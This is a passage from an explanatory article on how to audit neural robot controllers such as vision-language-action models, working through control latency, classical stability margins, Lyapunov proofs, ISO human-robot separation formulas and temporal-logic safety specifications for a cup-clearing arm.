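# Auditing neural robot controllers: what it would take to guarantee their safety

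## What a learned robot controller does and what auditing it means

A learned robot controller, also called a policy, is a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movements. For decades most robots ran on equations and code that people wrote for one task in one setting, such as welding the same seam on every car body on a production line. A learned controller gets its behaviour from examples, usually recordings of people operating a robot by remote control, and a large one can attempt many tasks on request. The most general controllers today are vision-language-action (VLA) models. To make one, developers take a vision-language model, which has already learned from web data to relate pictures to text, and train it further to output robot movements in response to camera images and a written instruction.

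Auditing a controller means collecting evidence that the robot will stay within stated limits. For simpler controllers, engineers can calculate a stability margin, which measures how much the system can change before it becomes unstable. Nobody can yet do this for a VLA model. A robot arm clearing cups from a kitchen table illustrates the difficulty. A person sits at the table with one hand among the cups. The arm should collect the cups and must not strike the hand.

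### One control cycle

The robotics company Physical Intelligence published a VLA model called π0.7 in April 2026. The paper, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), gives enough numbers to follow the arm through a full cycle.

The cycle starts with an observation. Up to four cameras supply images, which the software resizes to 448 by 448 pixels. One camera faces the scene from the front, one sits on each wrist, and mobile robots carry another at the rear. The network can also take in up to six earlier frames per camera, spaced a second apart. Joint sensors measure the arm's posture. The network also receives a text instruction, here "clear the cups", with optional notes on the speed and quality the operator wants.

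A vision-language backbone of about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) turns all this into internal signals called activations. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses these to produce an action chunk, the next 50 commands for the joints or the gripper. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so for them a chunk covers one second of motion. The robot executes only 15 or 25 of these commands before it switches to a newer chunk.

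A much simpler loop carries the commands out. For each joint, a proportional-derivative (PD) controller computes a motor effort, in its usual form

$$u = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

where $q^{*}$ is the position the network asked for, $q$ the measured position and $\dot q$ the joint's velocity. The gain $K_p$ sets how hard the motor pulls toward the target, and $K_d$ how strongly it damps the motion. Nothing in this formula refers to a camera. If the chunk contains a target on the far side of the person's hand, the motors pull the arm there, unless some separate safety system steps in. Such systems are common, and Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* counts them, along with the controllers, sensors and actuators, among the parts that determine how a robot executes a VLA model's output.

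The arm moves, the person may move, the cameras deliver new images, and the cycle repeats. Control engineers call the robot and whatever it touches the "plant", and the controller and plant together the "closed loop". An auditor has to consider the whole loop because each output changes the next input. A slightly clumsy motion can push a cup to a spot where it never appeared in the demonstrations, and the network must then produce a motion from an image unlike those in its training data.

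Chunks exist because large networks are slow. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains that one pass of the network serves many control steps. The robot typically executes the chunk open-loop, meaning that it does not use new images to correct the chunk along the way. π0.7 computes each new chunk while the robot is still executing the old one, and its training covers delays of up to 240 milliseconds. With that delay and 25 commands between passes, the last command executed from a chunk is based on images about 0.74 seconds old. In that time, the hand of a person at the table, moving at half a metre per second, travels 37 centimetres.

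Bigger networks need not be much slower. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, attached the same kind of action network to backbones of 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. The median time per chunk rose only from 115 milliseconds with a 2-billion-parameter backbone to 216 with the largest, because the largest uses only a fraction of its parameters on any given input. The largest needed four data-centre GPUs instead of one, and on a real robot the round trip took 384 milliseconds. Jabbour and Janapa Reddi (2024), in *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines*, put RT-2, a 55-billion-parameter model from 2023, at 1 to 3 cycles a second. Since then, the number of passes per second has grown less than the amount of motion each pass produces.

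### How the network produces a motion

The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways to generate motion with a network. One treats motion as text. Developers divide the range of each command into bins and give every bin a token, the same kind of unit a language model uses for a piece of a word. The network then generates a movement one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. This method reuses the machinery of language models unchanged, but generating tokens in sequence takes time, and the bins make the motion coarser.

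π0.7 and ScaleVLA instead start from random noise and refine it into a whole chunk. Their method is flow matching. In training, the software takes a demonstrated chunk $A$, draws a chunk of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstration. The network receives the mixture, $\tau$ and the observation $o$, and training penalises the squared difference between its output and $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot is working, the controller has no demonstration, so it draws fresh noise and moves it part of the way along the direction the network predicts. It then runs the action network again from the new point and repeats the process. ScaleVLA takes four such steps per chunk and π0.7 takes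 five. Diffusion controllers are similar, but their network learns to predict the noise in a corrupted chunk, and the controller removes some of that noise at each step.

Flow-matching and diffusion controllers are useful because people do the same task in different ways. Suppose the cup stands behind the person's hand, and half of the demonstrators reached around the hand on the left and half on the right. A network that has to give one best guess under a squared-error penalty learns the average of the two paths, which goes straight through the hand. A flow-matching or diffusion controller can keep both paths, because some draws of noise lead left and others lead right.

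A generative controller represents a probability distribution over chunks given the observation, which *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for Continuous and Consistent Robotic Action Generation* (2026) writes as $p(A \mid o)$, and the robot executes a sample from it. With identical images, instruction and joint readings, the arm may pass the hand on the left in one run and on the right in the next. Token-by-token models also vary in this way if they draw each token at random according to its probability, but a developer can prevent this by always taking the most probable token. Fixing the noise in a flow-matching controller makes a test repeatable, but the same noise with a slightly different image can still send the arm to the other side of the hand. An auditor therefore has to ask how probable a collision is, or whether the arm avoids the hand for every possible draw of noise.

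### Black boxes, glass boxes and evidence

A black box is a system about which we know only the inputs and outputs. A VLA model can be a black box even when its developer publishes every parameter, because reading five billion numbers does not reveal what the arm will do near a person's hand. A glass-box controller is one whose behaviour people can inspect, explain and bound. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) uses the term outside robotics, for learned controllers that manipulate air flows, and argues that interpretable policies are needed for trust and to support certification.

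An audit can measure how often a controller fails, explain how it works, or prove that a property holds over a whole set of conditions. These are answers to different questions, though people sometimes talk as if they were weaker and stronger versions of the same thing.

A measured failure rate comes from running the robot and counting failures, which doesn't require looking inside the controller. For example, a tester could put a dummy hand on the table, have the arm clear cups a thousand times, and record each contact. But the rate applies only to the conditions tested, and results can change a great deal when those conditions change. The policies that Yu and colleagues trained with their largest backbone completed 96.1% of tasks on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. On LIBERO-PRO, which alters the objects and scenes, they completed 45.1% without retraining, still the best average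 among the backbones tested. These figures also measure only task completion. If an arm hits a person's knuckles while putting a cup away, a benchmark that checks only where the cup ended up will count the attempt as a success.

An explanation of the mechanism identifies what inside the network produces the behaviour. Suppose researchers find an activation that rises as the hand gets close to the gripper, and the arm stops avoiding the hand when they suppress it. They can then explain the avoidance and make a good guess about when it will fail. For example, the activation might respond to bare skin but not to a glove, which a thousand trials with a bare dummy hand would not reveal. But the explanation covers only the mechanism the researchers found, and a network of this size may have others that override it.

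A proof shows that a limit holds under every condition in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. For the arm, it might show that for every position of the hand within 30 centimetres of the gripper, and every draw of noise, the gripper moves slower than 25 centimetres per second. The weak point is the mathematical description the proof relies on, which must cover how the arm responds to commands and what the cameras would record for each position of the hand. The guarantee does not apply where the real kitchen differs from that description.

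### Who wants the box open, and why

Jabbour and Janapa Reddi observed in 2024 that generative models lack the mathematically proven guarantees of stability, safety or performance that traditional control methods have. Those methods include the PID controller, which adds a term for accumulated error to the PD formula, and model predictive control, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over a mathematical model of the robot. A PID controller's guarantees hold only for the engineer's model of the system being controlled, and badly chosen gains can make an arm shake until it breaks. But the engineer can calculate whether the gains are bad before switching the robot on, whereas the user of a VLA model has no such calculation.

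A more recent call comes from *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper by the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 to build up research on interpreting, aligning and controlling large robot models. The paper puts typical success rates in published work at 80 to 90% on controlled benchmarks. Developers already have a strong reason to fix these failures, because a robot that fails one or two times in ten will not sell. The institute worries more about a robot that does very well in evaluations and then causes unexpected harm in use. More of the same testing is a poor defence against that kind of failure, which is the best reason to look inside the model. The white paper also compares more than $18.7 billion of investment in companies building such robots with dedicated safety funding that, to the institute's knowledge, "rounds to zero". The institute is itself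 asking for donations to this field, so its estimate is not neutral.

Its founders published what they describe as the first mechanistic interpretability study of VLA models, which examines the internal computations that produce the models' behaviour. They found that concepts from the original vision-language model survive the robot training. They also write that how those concepts combine with the robot's actions remains poorly understood, and that many techniques used on language models may not work on diffusion-based action experts. This is a problem for a model like π0.7, where the action expert produces the path around the hand.

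Not everyone agrees that protecting a person's hand is a reason to look inside the network. *Open questions in physical AI safety*, a post that maps unsolved problems in the field, describes keeping a robot from bumping into people as a solved problem that lies outside the model, and the model's decisions as the neglected part. This seems right for an arm behind a light curtain that cuts the power when anyone reaches in, but it is less convincing for an arm handing someone a cup at a kitchen table. The gripper has to come within centimetres of the person's fingers, so a rule that stops the arm near any hand also stops it from doing the job. Whether the approach is safe then depends on speed, grip and timing, which the network controls. Others would put layered guardrails around the network without looking inside it, as Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Beyond alignment*.

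### Networks in the innermost loop

In the π0.7 robots, a PD controller, which any control engineer can analyse, still sits between the network and the motors. Some developers are now replacing this kind of hand-written inner loop with a network. The best-known case is Helix 02, which controls the humanoid robots built by the company Figure.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller with three layers. System 2 works slowly, interpreting the scene and the spoken or written request. System 1 turns camera images, touch and joint readings into targets for every joint 200 times a second. System 0, a network of 10 million parameters, tracks those targets and handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, entirely in simulation, using over 200,000 parallel environments. By the company's count, System 0 replaces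 109,504 lines of handwritten C++.

This means losing code that engineers can read, step through and test one function at a time. It does not necessarily mean losing a proof, since Figure does not claim that the old code had one. A newsletter, *The Inner Loop, Solve or Predict* (2026), similarly contrasts networks with model predictive control, which Boston Dynamics uses for balance and reaching in its Atlas humanoid. According to the newsletter, one can read the optimisation problem and its explicit limits, while a network fails outside its training data in ways that are hard to predict and harder to certify.

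Figure states that System 0 ensures every motion is executed "smoothly, safely, and stably", but offers neither a proof nor a failure rate. Its main evidence is a video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that there are no data on error rates or on how many attempts the footage took. One good run shows that the robot can do the task, but it is little evidence of how often the robot would drop a plate, or hit someone who reached into the dishwasher at the wrong moment. Still, of the networks described here, System 0 is probably the easiest to prove something about, because it has 1/500 as many parameters as π0.7 and its inputs are joint states and body motion, not camera images.

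## What classical control theory guarantees

An engineer can calculate the stability margins of a simple control loop, such as one for a single robot joint, by hand. In an unstable loop, a small error causes oscillations that grow until the motors reach their limits or something breaks.

Suppose the joint takes velocity commands. A controller measures the joint's angle $q$, subtracts it from the target $q^{*}$, and commands a velocity proportional to the difference, the error $e$. The gain is $k = 4$ per second, so a joint that is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from its target gets a command of 0.4 radians per second. Sensing, computing and motor response together take $T = 0.1$ seconds, so the joint always responds to an error that is a tenth of a second old:

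$$\dot q(t) = k\,e(t-T), \qquad e = q^{*} - q$$

### Gain, phase and delay margins

To find the margins, engineers work out what happens to a sine wave that travels once around the loop. The joint's loop is linear, meaning that doubling an input doubles the output and that the effects of two inputs add up. A linear system turns a sine wave into another sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and timing. The loop transfer function describes both changes. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, write it as $L = PK$, the product of the plant $P$ and the controller $K$. For the joint it is

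$$L(s) = \frac{k\,e^{-sT}}{s}$$

The factor $1/s$ stands for the joint adding up velocity into position, and $e^{-sT}$ stands for the delay. Setting $s = j\omega$, where $\omega$ is the frequency in radians per second and $j$ is the square root of −1, gives a complex number for each frequency. Its magnitude is the factor by which the wave grows or shrinks, and its angle is the shift in timing, or phase:

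$$|L(j\omega)| = \frac{k}{\omega}, \qquad \angle L(j\omega) = -90^\circ - \omega T\cdot\frac{180^\circ}{\pi}$$

The controller subtracts the measured angle from the target, so the wave changes sign on each trip around the loop. If the wave returns at full size and half a cycle (180 degrees) late, the sign change makes it match the original wave exactly, and the joint keeps swinging with no input. This happens when $L(j\omega) = -1$. The margins measure how far the loop is from that condition.

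For the phase margin, we look for the frequency at which the wave returns at full size. Since $k/\omega = 1$ at $\omega = 4$, this is 4 radians per second. At that frequency the factor $1/s$ holds the wave back by 90 degrees, and the delay holds it back by another 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 radians, or 22.9 degrees. The phase margin is what remains before half a cycle:

$$180^\circ - 90^\circ - 22.9^\circ \approx 67^\circ$$

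A wave at 4 radians per second takes 0.29 seconds to go through 67 degrees, so the loop tolerates 0.29 seconds of extra delay, which is its delay margin. At a total delay of 0.39 seconds the joint swings back and forth about every 1.6 seconds and never settles.

To find the gain margin, we look for the frequency at which the wave returns half a cycle late. The delay must account for 90 degrees of that lag, which it does at $\omega = \pi/(2T) = 15.7$ radians per second. The wave then returns at 4/15.7, or about a quarter, of its original size, so the gain could rise by a factor of 3.9 before the joint became unstable. Engineers usually express this factor in decibels, as 20 log₁₀(3.9) ≈ 12 dB. Lowering the gain only makes this joint slower. Some machines need a minimum gain to stay stable, however, and for them Seiler and colleagues also define a lower limit.

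All three margins come from a single condition, because this loop is stable exactly when $kT < \pi/2$.

### Putting a slow network in the loop

Now suppose that a large network replaces the controller and computes the same velocity command from camera images. The largest ScaleVLA model has a round trip of 384 milliseconds. If this delay replaces the original 0.1 seconds, $kT$ is 1.54, just under the limit of 1.57, and the phase margin drops from 67 degrees to 2. If it adds to the 0.1 seconds, the loop is unstable. In the first case, an engineer could restore the 67 degrees by cutting the gain to about 1 per second, but the joint would then correct errors about four times more slowly.

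This calculation is too kind to the network in one respect, because it assumes that the network watches the joint continuously. With π0.7's timing, a new look at the scene comes every 0.5 seconds and takes effect up to 0.24 seconds later. Suppose the joint holds each commanded velocity until the next one arrives. If $e_n$ is the error at the $n$-th look, then with the full 0.24 seconds

$$e_{n+1} = e_n - 4\,(0.24\,e_{n-1} + 0.26\,e_n) = -0.04\,e_n - 0.96\,e_{n-1}$$

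The error now swings from side to side, and the swings shrink by only 2% every half-second. This joint takes about 17 seconds to halve its error, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the original. Raising the gain by just over 4% makes it unstable.

π0.7's PD loops keep the network's delay out of its joints, and an action chunk can slow a joint down as it nears the target. But any correction for the person's hand still has to go through the network. Between looks, the robot relies on the network's prediction of what the arm and the hand will do, and a stability margin for that outer loop would have to cover errors in the prediction.

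### Disk margins

Gain and phase margins each measure how much one quantity can change while everything else stays fixed, but real machines differ from their models in several ways at once. For example, the joint stays stable with almost four times its gain, or with 0.29 seconds of extra delay. But doubling the gain and adding 0.1 seconds of delay together raises $kT$ to 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, which makes the joint unstable.

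Disk margins cover such combinations. Seiler and colleagues multiply $L$ by a complex number, which can change gain and phase together, and find the largest disk of such numbers around 1 for which the loop stays stable. In the symmetric version, where the gain may rise or fall by the same factor, the size of the disk is

$$\alpha = \min_{\omega}\; \frac{2\,|1+L(j\omega)|}{|1-L(j\omega)|}$$

For the joint, $\alpha$ is about 1.03, which guarantees stability if the gain alone changes by a factor between 0.32 and 3.1, or the phase alone changes by up to 54 degrees. Both ranges are narrower than the classical ones, but the disk also covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. For example, if the gain doubles, stability is still guaranteed for phase changes of up to 43 degrees.

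A small combined change in gain and phase can make a loop unstable even when its gain and phase margins are both good. Seiler and colleagues give an example with a phase margin of 45 degrees that stays stable when its gain alone is multiplied by any factor between 0.2 and 2.1. They note that controllers designed by hand with graphs were usually too simple to have this problem. Automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers can improve both margins while making the loop more fragile. Because neural networks are a very rich class, good gain and phase margins would be weak evidence that a neural controller is robust. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, therefore certify the disk margin when they train small networks to control plants with known equations.

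A similar problem arises between joints, because moving one joint of an arm pushes on the others. Seiler and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified spinning satellite that has two control inputs. If an engineer tests one input at a time, the satellite tolerates any increase in gain and up to 90 degrees of phase shift. But if the first gain is 10% too low and the second is 10% too high, the satellite becomes unstable.

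### Margins in aerospace practice

Engineers can calculate a stability margin from theory, but they have to decide how large it should be. For launch vehicles, NASA's *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations* (2022) gives targets both for the nominal model and for models with parameters varied over their expected ranges. For military aircraft, *Achieving the Best Compromise between Stability Margins and Disturbance Rejection Performance* (Mansur, Lusardi and colleagues, 2009) cites a requirement of 6 dB of gain margin and 45 degrees of phase margin in the most critical configuration and flight condition. These margins may fall by up to half when engineers include large uncertainties about how the aircraft responds.

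| Loop | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| Launch vehicle as a rigid body, nominal model | 6 dB | 30° |
| Launch vehicle as a rigid body, parameters varied | 3 dB | 20° |
| Military aircraft, most critical condition | 6 dB | 45° |
| The joint, 0.1 s delay | 12 dB | 67° |
| The joint, 0.384 s delay | 0.2 dB | 2° |

A margin of 6 dB means the gain can double. NASA asks for a margin of 12 dB for bending vibrations that the controller suppresses by keeping its gain low.

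These values come from experience, and engineers argue about them. NASA allows lower margins after successful flights and analysis with a model validated by tests. Mansur and colleagues relaxed the requirements, from 6 dB of gain margin to 4 dB, so that a helicopter could resist gusts better. Two pilots flew both designs and found the one with standard margins more natural and predictable. The relaxed one felt nervous and made them overcontrol slightly. This small test suggests that a thin margin can affect how a machine behaves long before it becomes unstable.

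### Lyapunov's method

Gain and phase margins apply to linear loops. In 1892, the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a method that also works for nonlinear ones. The engineer looks for a function $V$ of the system's state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory until the system reaches the target. For a marble in a bowl, this function is the marble's energy. Friction drains the energy away, so the engineer knows the marble will end up at the bottom without calculating its path.

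For the joint without delay, the error obeys $\dot e = -ke$, and the squared error $V = e^2$ works:

$$\dot V = 2e\,\dot e = -2k\,e^2 = -8V$$

$V$ therefore shrinks in proportion to $e^{-8t}$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and after one second less than 2% of the original error is left. Whatever the starting error, the joint never gets further from its target than it was at the start. For example, if it starts within 0.1 radians of the target, it stays within 0.1 radians.

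The proof also works when the joint's behaviour isn't known exactly. A real motor has a top speed, so its velocity is some curve $g(e)$ rather than exactly $4e$. Then $\dot V = -2e\,g(e)$, which is negative as long as the motor always turns toward the target, whatever the exact shape of the curve. If something pushes the original joint off course at up to 0.1 radians per second, $V$ still decreases whenever the error is larger than 0.1/4 = 0.025 radians. The joint therefore settles to within about 0.025 radians of its target, which is 1.5 centimetres at the end of a 60-centimetre arm. An auditor would want a similar bound on the distance between the gripper and a person's hand.

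Finding $V$ is the hard part, and no general method exists. Even restoring the 0.1-second delay rules out the squared error, because $\dot V$ becomes $-2k\,e(t)\,e(t-T)$, which is briefly positive whenever the error has just changed sign. The loop is still stable, but proving this with a Lyapunov function requires one that depends on all the errors over the past tenth of a second. So failing to find a Lyapunov function does not show that a system is unstable.

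### What the guarantees rest on

The joint's numbers hold because we know the plant's equations, those equations are linear near the operating point, and a sensor measures the whole state, which is a single angle. Real machines do not fully meet any of these conditions, even without a neural network.

A stability margin calculated from a model can differ from the real machine's margin. Mansur and colleagues started from a helicopter model with 22 state variables, which engineers had fitted to flight data, and corrected it using further flights. For roll, the model predicted a gain margin of 7.3 dB, and the measured margin was 7.0 dB. For yaw, it predicted 13.2 dB, but the measured margin was 5.5 dB, below the 6 dB requirement. They traced the gap to a dynamic mode that the model left out. Models tend to be least accurate at high frequencies. Seiler and colleagues show measurements from many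 hard disk drives that match a simple model at low frequencies but diverge from it in both gain and phase at higher ones. A 45-degree phase margin may therefore be enough for a slow control loop but too little for a fast one on the same machine.

Most machines also have states that no sensor measures directly, so the controller has to estimate them. A linear-quadratic regulator is the feedback law that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. When it has measurements of the full state, and so needs no estimate, it always has at least 60 degrees of phase margin and 6 dB of gain margin. The LQG regulator adds a Kalman filter, which computes the best estimate of the state from noisy measurements. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this combination has no guaranteed margins, even though both parts are optimal.

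Doyle proved this with a system that has only two state variables. Suppose the real gain is $m$ times the gain that the filter assumes. The loop can be stable only if

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{d f}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}, \qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the random disturbances in the model and $q$ is the weight the designer puts on errors. With both equal to 1, a gain 5.6% too high makes the loop unstable. With both equal to 10,000, an error of 0.01% is enough. Some LQG regulators do have good margins, but Doyle concluded that designers must test each one. A network that works out the position of a hand from pixels also contains an estimator of sorts, and good average performance in training is no better a reason to assume that it has a margin.

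In manipulation, linearity is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Suppose the arm presses down on a sponge, and the controller commands a velocity proportional to the error in the contact force. This loop has the same form as the joint's, except that $k$ now includes the stiffness of whatever the arm is touching. If $k$ is 4 on the sponge, a surface four times as stiff gives 16, which is past the limit of 15.7. A ceramic plate is far more than four times as stiff, so an arm that presses gently on the sponge could hammer against the plate.

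Dry friction always opposes motion, so it reverses direction as the velocity passes through zero, and no linear approximation is valid where the joint is supposed to come to rest. The joint may stop short of the target because the command is too weak to move it. The accumulated-error term in a PID controller then keeps increasing the command until the joint breaks loose and overshoots, and the same thing can happen in the other direction.

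Engineers can analyse friction or contact in a single joint, but the number of cases multiplies with each added contact. Each contact point between a gripper and an object can be open, sticking or sliding, so ten points allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, each with its own equations. Proving each one stable would not be enough, because switching between stable systems can produce an unstable one. Rocket engineers face a milder version of this problem when propellant sloshes in tanks without baffles, and NASA warns that the standard analyses may not suffice there.

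### What is missing for a controller that acts on images

An auditor who tried to repeat the joint's calculation for the arm that clears cups would be missing the following.

- **A transfer function.** π0.7's four camera images contain 2.4 million numbers, and the network's response to them is nonlinear and varies with the instruction and the draw of noise. An engineer could approximate the network as linear around one particular set of images. But closing the loop also takes a model of how every pixel changes when the arm moves, which depends on the lighting, the cups and the person's sleeves. Once the arm has moved a few centimetres, the approximation may no longer hold.

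- **An agreed state.** The joint's state is one angle. The state of the kitchen table includes where the cups are, how full they are, how fast the hand is moving and perhaps what the person is about to do. Nobody has a complete list, and the cameras do not measure these things directly. Without a list, the auditor cannot write down a Lyapunov function, because it has to be a function of something.

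- **An equilibrium.** The joint has a target angle where it should come to rest. "Clear the cups" allows many different final arrangements, and the person may put down another cup at any time. The auditor could try using the number of cups left on the table as $V$. But an arm that first moves a plate out of the way makes no progress by that measure, while an arm that sweeps every cup onto the floor brings it straight to zero.

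## Stating the safety property to be checked

A specification is a precise statement of what the robot must always or never do. Checking it requires only the quantities it mentions, so an auditor can check one property of the arm without a complete list of what is on the kitchen table. "Do not strike the hand" is not yet a specification because it leaves open whether a light touch while passing a cup counts as a strike, and whether the arm has failed if the person swings a hand into it.

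### From a wish to a distance

Factories handle this with speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how far away the person is, and the robot must always be able to stop before the two could meet. The distance this takes is the protective separation distance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the formula in 2016, in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066:

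$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

With constant speeds, $S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s)$ is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and then brakes, $S_r = v_r T_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

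Suppose the hand moves toward the gripper at 1.6 metres per second and the gripper toward the hand at 0.5. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm stops 0.3 seconds later, after another 0.08 metres. Before the allowances for sensing, the distance is

$$1.6\,(0.1+0.3) + 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.77 \text{ m}$$

Most of this distance is the person's own movement, and each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 21 centimetres. If the arm relied on π0.7 to detect the hand, with commands based on images up to 0.74 seconds old, the required distance would be 2.1 metres.

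The total also depends on the allowances. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 8 centimetres for intrusion and 2 for each position error, which would bring the total here to 0.89 metres. The hand speed is also debatable. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a related standard, ISO 13855, which sets 1.6 metres per second for a walking body but 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. The second value seems more appropriate at a table, and it raises the 0.77 metres to 0.93. According to the same paper, a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing controller and on where it is in its stride, so engineers can only use the worst time they have measured. For a humanoid, then, a number in the specification already depends on how a learned controller behaves.

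*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) traces the separation formulas from the 2016 document into Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot applications. The annex is normative, so anyone claiming to comply with the standard must follow it. But the standard excludes household products and workplaces open to the public (ISO, 2025). An auditor of a kitchen robot can still use the formulas, but this standard does not require it.

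The formula also has an awkward consequence for the kitchen. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the requirement $S \ge S_p$, where $S$ is the current distance, into a limit on how fast the robot may approach. The limit is the speed $v_{max}$ at which the protective separation distance equals the current distance:

$$v_h\left(T_r + \frac{v_{max}}{a_s}\right) + v_{max}\,T_r + \frac{v_{max}^2}{2a_s} + C = S$$

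Here $a_s$ is the robot's braking deceleration, so the arm needs $v_{max}/a_s$ seconds and $v_{max}^2/(2a_s)$ metres to stop, and $C$ covers all the sensing error. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, a human speed of 1.6 metres per second and an allowance of 25 centimetres. With these values the arm may approach at up to 0.56 metres per second from a metre away, and may not approach at all within 49 centimetres, so it cannot clear the cups while the person's hand is among them.

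The standard's other option is power and force limiting, which permits contact but limits how hard it can be. The speed limit then becomes

$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}}$$

where $F_{max}$ is the permitted force, $k$ the stiffness of the body part, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ the effective masses of the robot and the body part. The arm can now work next to the hand, slowly. The auditor has had to decide what "strike" means, and has settled on contact above a certain force.

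### Writing the requirement as a formula

The simplest form of specification has a precondition on the network's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. For a controller $f$ that receives an observation $o$ and noise $\epsilon$, it is

$$\forall\, o, \epsilon:\quad P(o,\epsilon) \Rightarrow Q(f(o,\epsilon))$$

The safety property is that whenever the inputs satisfy $P$, the output satisfies $Q$. For example, if the controller receives the measured distance to the hand, $P$ could be "the distance is below 0.77 metres" and $Q$ could be "every commanded speed is zero".

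A generative controller complicates $P$ because Gaussian noise is unbounded and a proof usually needs bounds. Suppose each chunk has 50 commands for seven joints and a gripper, so the controller draws 400 random numbers per chunk. If the precondition covers only numbers within four standard deviations of zero, 2.5% of chunks fall outside it, or about one every 20 seconds if the controller produces a new chunk every half second. Widening the range to six standard deviations reduces this to about one per week of continuous operation, but the proof then has to cover a much larger set.

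A precondition and postcondition also cover only one pass of the network. The controller can command zero speed every time it should, and the arm can still coast into the hand while it brakes. A reach-avoid property covers the whole motion. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write it as two conditions:

$$\forall s \in I\;\; \exists t \in [0..T]:\;\; \tau(\{s\})_t \subseteq G$$

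$$\forall t \in [0..T]:\;\; \tau(I)_t \cap A(t) = \emptyset$$

$I$ is the set of starting states, and $\tau(I)_t$ contains every state the closed loop could be in at step $t$, under any disturbance and lighting that the auditor has allowed for. The first condition requires the robot to get from every starting state into the goal set $G$, for example the states with all cups on the tray. The second requires it never to enter the unsafe set $A(t)$. Both are needed because an arm that never moves satisfies the second condition, and an arm that knocks the hand aside on its way to the tray can satisfy the first.

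No controller can prevent the person from reaching toward an arm that is standing still, so no controller could satisfy the property if $A$ were every state in which the hand is closer than 0.77 metres. The auditor can instead require the arm to stop in time, which calls for a language that can express deadlines.

Signal temporal logic is such a language. As Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, its basic statements have the form $\mu(s) \ge c$, where $\mu$ calculates a number from the state and $c$ is a threshold. The operator $\Box_{[a,b]}$ means "at every moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now", and $\Diamond_{[a,b]}$ means "at some moment" in that interval. With $d$ for the distance to the hand and $v$ for the gripper's speed, a first attempt for a one-minute task is

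$$\Box_{[0,60]}\big(d < 0.77 \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,0.4]}\; v \le 0.001\big)$$

Whenever the hand is within 0.77 metres, the gripper's speed must drop to a millimetre per second or less at some point in the next 0.4 seconds. Even an arm that stops for an instant and then lurches forward, several times a second, satisfies this requirement. Replacing the speed condition with $\Diamond_{[0,0.4]}\Box_{[0,1]}\; v \le 0.001$ requires the arm to stop within 0.4 seconds and stay at rest for a second. Once it has stopped, the arm must then remain at rest for as long as the hand is close.

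The logic also gives each recorded run a score, called its robustness. For the simpler rule that the hand is never within 0.77 metres, this is

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 60}\big(d(t) - 0.77\big)$$

If the closest approach was 0.82 metres, the robustness is +0.05, and if it was 0.70 metres, it is −0.07. For "at some moment", the robustness is the maximum over the run instead of the minimum. A tester can use the robustness to find runs that nearly failed. Formulas that combine distance and speed need more care because their robustness compares metres with metres per second, so the tester's choice of scale affects which run looks worst.

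A robustness of 5 centimetres means that the recorded distances could all have been 5 centimetres smaller without breaking the rule. This is not a stability margin, because if the hand had really been 5 centimetres closer, the cameras would have recorded different images and the network might have moved the arm differently.

### From pixels to meanings

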